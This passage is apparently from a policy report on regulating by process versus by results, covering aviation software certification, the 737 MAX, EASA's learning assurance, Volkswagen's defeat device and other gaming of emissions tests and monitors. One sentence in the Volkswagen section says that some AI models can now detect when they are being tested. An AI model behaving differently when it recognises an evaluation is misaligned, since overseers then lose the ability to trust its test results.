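Suppose engineers run the software for n hours, in conditions just like real flight, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still believable at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean record this long would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

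After 1,000 hours without a failure, the engineers can say only that the software fails less than about three times in 1,000 hours. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 100 computers at once would cut this to about 3,400 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers fixed the fault, they would also have to consider whether the fix had introduced a new one.

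In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the case with a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that engineers testing software that just met this target should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000 computers.

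They also considered whether engineers could predict a program's final failure rate from how quickly it improves as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as engineers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

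Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down so much because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the computers vote on the output. Experiments found that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Different programmers make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. The failure rates therefore cannot be multiplied together, and measuring how often the versions fail at the same time would take as long as the original test.

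Even decades of passenger service may not be enough to show that an aircraft meets the required failure rate. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* considers the Airbus A320 family after about 100 million hours of flight. It concludes that those hours alone could show only that the family's catastrophic failure rate was probably no worse than one in 100 million per hour, which is ten times the permitted rate.

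Some of these limits have eased since 1993, because faster and cheaper computers let engineers simulate far more flying. Butler and Finelli accepted that if a system received only one input a month, engineers could test it in weeks by feeding it inputs much faster than in real life. But flight-control software typically receives ten or more inputs a second, which left much less room to speed up testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at that paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that with more simulation, the doubt shifts to whether the simulator behaves like a real aircraft and whether the program that checks the software's answers can recognise a wrong one. Tests of AI models raise similar doubts.

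### What the FAA accepts instead

The usual alternative is a standard called DO-178. RTCA, an American organisation of aviation companies and regulators, wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The first edition came out in 1982 and the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the agency's rules on software.

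For a computer that moves fuel between an aircraft's tanks, the manufacturer first works out the worst that could happen if the computer stopped working or did the wrong thing. That worst case determines the software's level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the manufacturer must meet. The counts below are Rushby's for DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard.

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
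|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |

Most of the objectives concern how the manufacturer develops the software. The manufacturer plans the work, writes down what the software must do, breaks these requirements into more detailed ones, and writes code to meet them. It must be able to trace each item back to the one it came from, so that an inspector can find out why any line of code is there. Reviewers check each stage, and for some objectives they must be independent of the development team. The manufacturer must also control changes, so that everyone knows which version the tests covered.

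Level A software also needs a demanding kind of testing called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the fuel computer should open a valve if a tank is low and a pump is running. Testers must show that each condition affects the result by itself, which they can do with three tests. The valve should open when both conditions are true, and stay shut when only the first is true and when only the second is true. For a decision with ten conditions, eleven well-chosen tests can be enough, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

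The manufacturer sends the FAA a plan, a summary of what it did and an index of the exact software version. It must make everything else this work produces available if the FAA asks, including the requirements, test results and review records. Officials can therefore read a short account and follow up any part that worries them.

DO-178 lets engineers choose their programming language and tools, so it's less prescriptive than its length suggests. But it requires them to carry out certain activities and produce certain documents, and it sets no maximum failure rate for the finished software. In the National Academies' grid, the one-in-a-billion target is a requirement about ends, but for software the FAA in practice accepts compliance with requirements about means.

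A manufacturer can propose another method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows this if the alternative ensures an equivalent level of software safety, according to its *AMC 20-115D* (2017). It can be hard to show that two methods are equivalent, because DO-178B mostly did not explain the purpose of each objective. Rushby uses the example of the valve-style tests, which obviously make testing more thorough. Because engineers must derive these tests from the written requirements, the tests also expose code that no requirement accounts for and force engineers to write detailed requirements. An engineer who proposed a better way of finding bugs might lose both of the other benefits without realising it.

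DO-178B used the word "test" so often that companies struggled to get credit for mathematically proving a property of their software instead. A supplement explaining how to do so came nineteen years later, with DO-178C. Rushby's remedy is to write down the purpose of each objective. This would also take little effort in a disclosure rule, and would help a regulator decide whether a new kind of evidence serves the same purpose.

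### Whether a good process makes safe software

In the table above, catastrophic failures must be a hundred times rarer than hazardous ones, yet moving from level B to level A adds only one objective and more independent checking. The objectives concern whether the software is correct, not how often it fails, and no one has shown that these extra steps make it a hundred times more reliable.

The committee behind DO-178 looked for a way to estimate the chance of remaining software errors, decided that no method was trustworthy enough, and left such numbers out of the standard. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators were requiring a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting a kind of evidence that was not good enough.

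They also calculated how much confidence a good record justifies. Suppose a company has used the same development method n times and produced ultra-reliable software every time. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, we should estimate the chance that it works next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the method fails, far more than one in a billion, and even this estimate assumes that somebody could confirm the ten earlier successes.

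Littlewood and Strigini revisited the subject in 2011 and still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices make software more likely to be dependable. Nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which considered software certification in general, concluded that some schemes were largely ineffective and some counterproductive.

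The best reply starts from what careful development is supposed to achieve. Engineers review and trace software to remove every dangerous fault, and software without dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. So process evidence may tell us how likely it is that the software is perfect in this sense. Rushby, building on work by Strigini, Littlewood and others, puts the idea in a formula:

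chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect

Evidence about the process can reduce the estimated chance that a dangerous fault remains, and testing can reduce the estimated chance that faulty software fails in a given use. Suppose a regulator puts the first chance at one in 10,000, and tests show that the second is no more than one in 1,000. Multiplying them gives a chance of failure of at most one in ten million per use, and the testers needed only a few thousand trials.

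The safety record offers some support for the certification process. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not blamed a software error for any crash in passenger service. But he doubted that the record proved as much as it seemed to, because software had contributed to several alarming incidents, and he thought the true failure rate might be around one in ten million hours or worse. The National Research Council describes one incident in which a Boeing 777 flying from Perth in 2005 warned its pilots that it was going too fast and also about to stall, and climbed 2,000 feet without their command. The computer had logged an earlier sensor failure, but it did not check the log after its power was switched off and on again.

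Rushby also lists other possible reasons for the good record. A few experienced companies build most aircraft systems, designs change slowly, and investigators study every accident. Airliner makers also test their software heavily as part of the whole aircraft. DO-178 might therefore explain only part of the record, and an industry that adopted the same paperwork without these conditions might benefit much less from it.

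Both sides accept the development process as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini agree that good practice is evidence that software may be free of faults, and the National Research Council holds that any convincing case for software will inevitably appeal to how it was developed, because tests alone are usually insufficient. The two sides still disagree about how much confidence a given process justifies, which nobody has measured. Littlewood and Strigini prefer, where possible, to design the surrounding system to survive a software failure. British nuclear regulators took this approach in the early 1990s. They told companies in guidance never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever evidence they had, so a company that needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate safety system.

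### Small aircraft: broad rules and accepted standards

For small aircraft, the FAA has moved away from detailed requirements. Its Part 23 regulations cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds or less. By the 2010s, manufacturers were complaining that these rules were based on old designs and made new safety equipment expensive to certify. In the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, Congress told the FAA to rewrite them, and the new version took effect in August 2017.

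For spins, the old rules required a test pilot to put an ordinary single-engine aeroplane into a spin for one turn or three seconds, whichever took longer, and recover within one more turn. Under the new rules, the aeroplane must not tend to go out of control inadvertently. A manufacturer can still test recovery from spins, or it can fit a system that stops the pilot from entering one. Such a system may save more lives, because many fatal spins start too close to the ground for any pilot to recover.

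Nobody could certify an aeroplane from such a broad sentence alone, so the manufacturer must also choose a means of compliance that the FAA accepts. Many accepted means come from ASTM International, a private standards body whose committees include manufacturers and regulators. A company can also propose its own. The hope was that committees could update a standard much faster than the FAA could change a regulation, but the FAA still has to accept each standard before anyone can rely on it, so part of the delay remains. The FAA also let manufacturers keep using most of the old prescriptive rules as a means of compliance, so a cautious company can carry on almost as before.

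There is little evidence about the results. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not set up measures to tell whether the rewrite was achieving its aims. Accident statistics will not show this soon, because companies certify few new small aeroplanes and owners fly the old ones for decades. An early test of the rules' flexibility was also discouraging. Several companies developing electric air taxis had expected to use the new Part 23, but in 2022 the FAA decided to certify these aircraft as a special class, with requirements drawn up for each design. The rewrite shows that a regulator can replace detailed rules with broad ones and accepted standards, but it is still unknown whether this makes flying safer or new designs cheaper.

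### The 737 MAX: a description that went out of date

Rushby reported in 2011 that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178 offers limited protection against bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument for safety that DO-178C leaves unstated, and found that this argument relies on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the larger system. If these are wrong, a company can meet every software objective and still produce something dangerous.

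Boeing's 737 MAX is the worst example. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On 29 October 2018 off Indonesia, and again on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS, which was following its requirements, to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

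Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights had shown a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger a much larger movement, and MCAS could repeat the movement after the pilots had corrected it.

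Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. As the table above shows, the permitted rate for a major failure is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures. Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots therefore made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

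After the crashes, the FAA invited NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions to examine how it had certified the flight controls. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS and had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Descriptions of parts of it were scattered through many documents, which went to different groups of officials. The panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a closer review if they had understood the details.

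The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, knowing only the earlier version. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

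Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's checking. American law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA but are paid by the company. Rushby had defended an earlier form of this arrangement. He acknowledged that it could look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but thought that insiders may know a system better than any outsider could, and that the FAA could not otherwise find enough people to check so much work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

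The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that this arrangement had kept information from the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The international panel thought that a high level of delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA understands the design and stays involved, but that the FAA did neither well enough with MCAS. The two findings are compatible, because a regulator that relies on insiders for its knowledge will struggle to notice what they leave out.

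Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice within five months, the system needed repair.

In the case of MCAS, a bare statement that Boeing had assessed the risk would have been true but useless. Disclosing test results could have shown that test pilots coped, but those results depended on how strong MCAS was at the time and which alarms the pilots faced. The FAA most needed a description of how MCAS worked, and it had one, but the description was fragmented and partly out of date. When a mitigation changes during development, the duty to update its description may therefore matter as much as the duty to write it.

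Congress took a similar view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Makers of large airliners must now give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots. They must also report later design changes or discoveries that materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and managers who interfere with them risk a fine. The FAA revised its guidance on failure rates in 2024, partly to carry out the Act. The revised guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

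### Learning assurance

Machine learning undermines the main technique in DO-178, which is tracing code back to requirements. An inspector can do this with conventional code, but a neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement. If the network mistakes a road for a runway, the cause may be a gap in its training images rather than an error in the code.

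The European regulator, EASA, developed learning assurance, which extends process evidence to the training of a system, in a concept paper on machine learning. Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that recognises runways. It would first define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as types of runway, weather and times of day. It would then have to show that its images covered those conditions, and explain how it collected and labelled them. It would keep separate images for the final test, record how it trained the network, and check that the network also worked on images it had not seen. Finally, it would check that the version installed in the aircraft behaved like the one it had trained. EASA's paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities lists controls on the selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of data alongside more familiar evidence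 such as robustness tests.

These are not yet binding requirements for certifying aircraft. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and opened it to comment for three months, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal offers technical guidance in line with the European Union's AI Act, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

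The old objection to DO-178 also applies to learning assurance, since nobody knows how much safer a well-documented training set makes an aircraft. Learning assurance also works only if the company can say in advance what conditions its system will operate in. The maker of a runway detector can list the kinds of runway and weather it must handle, and an inspector can compare that list with the training images. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such list, because users may ask about almost anything. The developer could still describe where its training data came from and what it filtered out, but a regulator would find it much harder to judge whether the data covered enough.

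## Emission limits and mandated technology: gaming on one side, ossification on the other

Pollution is easier to measure than the reliability of an airliner's software. An instrument in an exhaust pipe or chimney can show within minutes how much of a pollutant is coming out, so governments have long set numerical limits on emissions. They have also sometimes made firms install particular equipment. Because outsiders can measure pollution too, researchers have checked how both kinds of rule worked. They have found widespread gaming of the limits, but the evidence that equipment rules hold back technology is more mixed.

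### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

A car has to pass an emissions test before its manufacturer can sell it in the United States or Europe. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the procedure. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American pattern imitates a trip through a city and covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes. Regulators publish the pattern, the room temperature and the other conditions so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. But this also means that manufacturers know exactly what conditions the car will experience during a test.

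Diesel engines are hard to clean up because the remedies conflict. Volkswagen fitted some cars with a trap that stores nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Such a trap fills up within five minutes. The engine empties it by running on a richer fuel mixture for a few seconds, which wastes fuel and produces soot. A filter catches the soot, but heavy use wears it out. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000.

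Volkswagen engineer James Liang later pleaded guilty to his part in cheating on emissions tests. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*, he admitted that he and others had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limits, so they designed software to recognise the test instead.

Volkswagen's software started each drive in its clean mode and switched to a dirtier one only when something ruled out a test. This was safer for the company because high emissions during a test could have lost it permission to sell the car, whereas using the clean mode unnecessarily only burned a little extra fuel.

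The main check compared distance with time. For each official test, the software stored upper and lower limits on how far the car should have travelled at any moment. If a driver joined a motorway and covered 15 kilometres in the first ten minutes, the software could rule out the American city test, in which the car would have covered only about six. Once it had ruled out every test on its list, it changed modes. The list grew over the years from none to ten, and for the last three tests the software also checked the steering wheel. A car on rollers doesn't need steering, so if the driver turned the wheel by more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software ruled out those tests too.

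The legal term for such software is "defeat device", which covers anything that makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the software for Volkswagen group engines and found a potential defeat device in 406. They also found a simpler, timer-based one in a Fiat. They saw strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code for both companies, and that the car makers had switched it on. Bosch's technical documents described Volkswagen's version in detail, under the name "acoustic condition".

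### What happened on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California carrying portable emissions instruments. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car exceeded the American limit on nitrogen oxides by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. On rollers in California's own laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified both as Volkswagens.

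The third car met the limit except on hilly rural roads, so a diesel could comply in most ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues warned that they could not generalise from three cars. But cold engines did not explain the difference between laboratory and road results, because the researchers warmed up the engines before each road test, and a warm engine normally pollutes less than a cold one.

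The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States had the software. Some of them emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

American law already required a kind of method disclosure. A manufacturer applying to sell a car had to describe and justify any device that could weaken the emission controls. Volkswagen left out its software, and in September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation accusing the company of that omission as well as of installing a defeat device. The disclosure requirement did not prevent the fraud, and an official reading the application could not easily see what was missing. But once outsiders had tested the cars on the road, the omission gave the EPA a clear violation to charge.

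### Gaming that needs no secret software

In a similar earlier EPA case, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 to use a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. The official test ran with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

A larger case involved the makers of heavy truck engines. The laboratory test for these engines averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how manufacturers programmed engines to meet the limit under those conditions but switch, after a long stretch on the open road, to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. The trucks released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which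 may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers denied using defeat devices but settled with the EPA for $83 million in 1998, about ten years before the first of the Volkswagens went on sale.

These cases ended in fines, but a manufacturer can also exploit a test without clearly breaking its rules. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied the European fuel consumption test, which also determined each car's official carbon emissions. Until 2007, no binding European limit depended on the result. The European Union then announced a limit on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and several countries began to base car taxes on the same figures.

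To find out how much fuel cars really used, Reynaert and Sallee obtained records from a Dutch company that supplies fuel cards to drivers of company cars. Each time drivers filled up, they entered the reading on the odometer. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million transactions by about 266,000 drivers. They compared each car's consumption on the road with its official figure:

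performance gap = (road consumption − official consumption) / official consumption

Real fuel consumption exceeded the official figure by an average of around 12 per cent for the oldest models in the data and almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. At 55 per cent, a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres burns 6.2. Official consumption fell steeply after 2006, while real consumption fell much less, and the researchers calculate that about 65 per cent of the improvement in the tests was false. The gap widened for every manufacturer they examined.

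The gap could have grown for reasons other than gaming, such as worse traffic or a change in which models people bought. When Reynaert and Sallee adjusted for model, fuel type, month of driving and each driver's annual distance, it still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points in most versions of the analysis. People whose employers pay for their fuel may drive wastefully, but this would distort the trend only if their habits had changed over the same years. The researchers could not compare regulated manufacturers with unregulated ones because the limit applied to all of them, so their case rests mainly on timing, which fits well.

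The European procedure left a lot of room for gaming. Manufacturers paid the laboratories that ran the tests. They could remove optional equipment and side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres. Some also used technology that performed better in the gentle official test than in traffic, though they may not have intended to mislead.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers overestimated how much fuel they would save, but gaming also lowered manufacturers' compliance costs and so kept car prices down. The price effect was much larger, so buyers were better off on balance, leaving aside the damage from the extra carbon. Even buyers who find out about gaming may therefore have little reason to press for stricter tests.

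### Cleaner air on the days that count

Governments game limits as well. The EPA sets national limits on fine particles in outdoor air, and if a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter controls and its state may lose federal money for roads. An old EPA estimate put the cost of running an air monitor at about $41,000 a year per site for daily use and $21,000 for use one day in six. The EPA allowed many sites to use the cheaper schedule and published the dates a year in advance.

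Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite to see what happened on the other five days. The satellite passed over every site each morning and recorded how much the particles in the air dimmed the sunlight, whether or not the monitor on the ground was running. Zou studied 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013 with this model:

ln(particles at a site on a given day) = β × (1 if the monitor is off, 0 if it is on) + effects of date, site and weather + error

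The weather and the economy do not follow a six-day cycle, so average pollution should be the same on monitored and unmonitored days unless people respond to the monitoring schedule. Zou found that pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on days when the monitors were off. He found no such difference at sites with daily monitoring, and the difference disappeared where the EPA retired a monitor, even though the official calendar continued. Both checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation.

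The average difference of 1.6 per cent is small, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it combines places in no danger of exceeding the limit with places close to it. The difference exceeded 7 per cent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and there was none when the level had been far below it. At sites monitored every third day, Zou found no statistically significant difference overall, which suggests that a modest increase in monitoring can remove much of the incentive to game.

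Zou also found that public warnings may explain part of the difference. When local officials expect bad air, they can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a day when the monitors were running. This affected only about 100 warnings in ten years, too few to account for the whole difference, and Zou could not observe whether officials also telephoned factories.

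Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a cruder tactic, switching off the monitor when the air is bad. They compared the timing of shutdowns with local pollution alerts for more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on alert days.

### Why a simple limit needs a long rulebook

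A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would begin screening cars for defeat devices. It reserved the right to test any car under any conditions drivers might reasonably meet in normal use. This added little to the written rules but made tests much harder for a defeat device to detect.

European regulators wrote a longer test procedure. Officials had been working on a road test before the scandal, and ICCT (2014) used data from members of the group that was drafting it. Road tests became part of European approval in 2017, alongside a new laboratory test that runs for 30 minutes instead of 20 and has stricter rules for preparing the car. The road test rules specify the mix of town, country and motorway driving, the length of the trip, and the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that count. Manufacturers must also give the authorities a confidential description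 of how their emission controls work and when they reduce those controls. Regulators therefore responded to the gaming of results partly by requiring more disclosure of methods.

The limit still leaves the design to the manufacturer, but the test for compliance has become highly prescriptive. Regulators cannot easily avoid this by keeping the test vague. In 1972 an American appeals court sent back part of a rule on crash protection because the government had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. A fair test has to be somewhat predictable, and manufacturers can exploit that predictability.

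The old European test missed a great deal. A later ICCT analysis of diesel cars built before road testing began found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides in at least 77 per cent of the tests and vehicle averages in each dataset it reviewed. The ICCT set the threshold for suspicion itself, and a high reading does not prove that a car has an illegal device. Still, the figure suggests that these cars' emission controls were normally weak on the road.

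Drawing on failures like these, Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance rules work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor the result they want. One of his examples of bad definition is the medicine bottle, which The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* explains. American regulators required bottles that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults could not open the bottles either, so they left the caps off and exposed children to the medicine. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them.

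The original American crash test for air bags measured safety badly. It used a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it killed some children and small adults in minor accidents. In the Volkswagen case, the EPA had defined the result clearly and could measure it accurately, but its monitoring failed because the cars could detect when they were being tested. Some AI models can now do the same. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese calls it shocking that discovering the cheating took so many years and depended on a small non-profit group.

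His examples show how performance rules can fail but not how often. He accepts that firms also game other kinds of rule, and he does not want governments to abandon performance standards. For the bottles and the air bags, regulators improved the test instead of prescribing a design. Performance rules may therefore be easier to repair than his examples suggest, as long as somebody notices the problem and the regulator can afford better measurement.

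### A limit that only one machine could meet

An inspector can check a prescriptive rule more easily than an emission limit, by looking for the required equipment. American rules for new coal-fired power plants came close to prescribing equipment from the late 1970s.

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages people's lungs. In 1971 the EPA limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat from the coal. A power company could comply by buying low-sulphur coal, much of which came from western states, or by fitting a scrubber, a tower in which a spray of water and crushed limestone absorbs sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas.

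Congress removed most of that choice in its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. It told the EPA to require new plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide, however clean their coal was. The EPA's 1979 rule set the figure at 90 per cent for most coal and 70 per cent for the cleanest. A plant burning western coal that would release one pound per million units without controls would have met the 1971 limit with no equipment. Under the new rule it had to remove 70 per cent of that pound, which in practice required a scrubber.

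Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler gave a political explanation in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states feared losing customers to cleaner western coal. If every new plant needed a scrubber, companies had less reason to pay for cleaner coal. The eastern producers therefore supported the same rule as environmental groups that wanted the best available controls everywhere. Ackerman and Hassler also pointed out that the rule gave companies a reason to keep running old plants, which did not need scrubbers.

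Congress had in effect prescribed scrubbers, although the 1979 rule looked like a performance standard because it required a percentage reduction in emissions and named no technology. The White House budget office considers it "misleading and inappropriate" to call a standard a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it, as Bennear and Coglianese note in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*.

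In 1990 Congress tried a different approach for existing plants. It set a national cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants, which would eventually cut their emissions to about half of the 1980 level, and divided the cap into allowances to emit one ton each. The limits applied to the dirtiest plants from 1995 and to most of the others from 2000. A company that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not. Bennear and Coglianese class this as a performance standard too, in which a firm's limit is the number of allowances it holds.

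Plants had to measure the gas in their chimneys continuously, so there was no half-hour test to recognise. A company also paid $2,000 for every ton it emitted without an allowance. This probably explains much of the difference between sulphur trading and the car tests.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, even though coal plants generated 25 per cent more electricity. They attribute part of the fall to the deregulation of the railways in 1980, which made western coal much cheaper to transport and would have reduced emissions somewhat even without trading.

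### What the patents show

Critics of mandated technology often argue that it removes the incentive to invent anything better. Under the 1979 rule, a company gained nothing by removing 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide instead of 90, whereas under trading it could sell the allowances it no longer needed. Suppose a plant's coal would release 100,000 tons a year without controls. Going from 90 to 95 per cent removal would cut its emissions from 10,000 tons to 5,000, and if allowances sold for $150 each, the company could earn $750,000 a year.

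The economist David Popp tested this argument with patents in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003). The number of new scrubber patents peaked before trading began, so counting patents alone would have favoured the old rules. Popp therefore combined the patents with data from individual power plants to see whether scrubbers became cheaper to run or removed more sulphur dioxide as inventions accumulated.

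He found that new patents before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to operate, but he found little evidence that they made them better at removing pollution. Patents from the 1990s did improve removal. This fits the incentives, since a company that must buy a scrubber wants a cheap one, and being able to sell allowances gives it a reason to want an effective one too.

Popp observed only one change of regime, so anything else that altered scrubbers in the 1990s could have contributed to the finding. Companies also had more choice about installing a scrubber after 1990. Those that still chose one may have had the most to gain from high removal, and manufacturers may have sold them better equipment that could have been built earlier. In that case, the old rule would still have delayed the use of better scrubbers, though perhaps not their invention.

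Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell tell the history differently in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005). They interviewed experts and studied patents, government research spending, technical conferences, and the cost and performance of scrubbers. Inventors filed few patents on controlling sulphur dioxide until the government began to regulate it seriously. Patenting rose sharply around 1970 and stayed high for two decades under the traditional rules. Regulation, or the expectation of it, appeared to stimulate invention more than government research money did. As companies installed more scrubbers, engineers learned from running them, and later models were cheaper and worked better.

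Taylor and colleagues concluded that this history does not support the claim that trading encourages innovation better than traditional regulation, and added that trading may have discouraged some innovation. The older rules had supported work on alternatives such as dry scrubbers, which use much less water. After 1990 many companies found it cheaper to switch to low-sulphur coal, so the market for these alternatives shrank.

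The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taylor and colleagues mainly explain why people invented so much under the old rules, and Popp explains what their inventions were for. A mandate can attract inventors by creating a market for a technology, but give them no reason to exceed the required level. Lawmakers who mandate a technology when few firms use it may therefore speed up its development at first, and the loss of further improvements may appear only later.

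### Frozen technology and frozen rules

Either the technology or the rule can ossify without the other. Scrubbers are weak evidence of ossified technology, because engineers kept improving them in some respects, but they are better evidence of an ossified rule. The EPA did not tighten the 1979 sulphur dioxide requirement for new coal plants until 2006, when it raised the required removal rate to 95 per cent, although the law required it to review such standards regularly.

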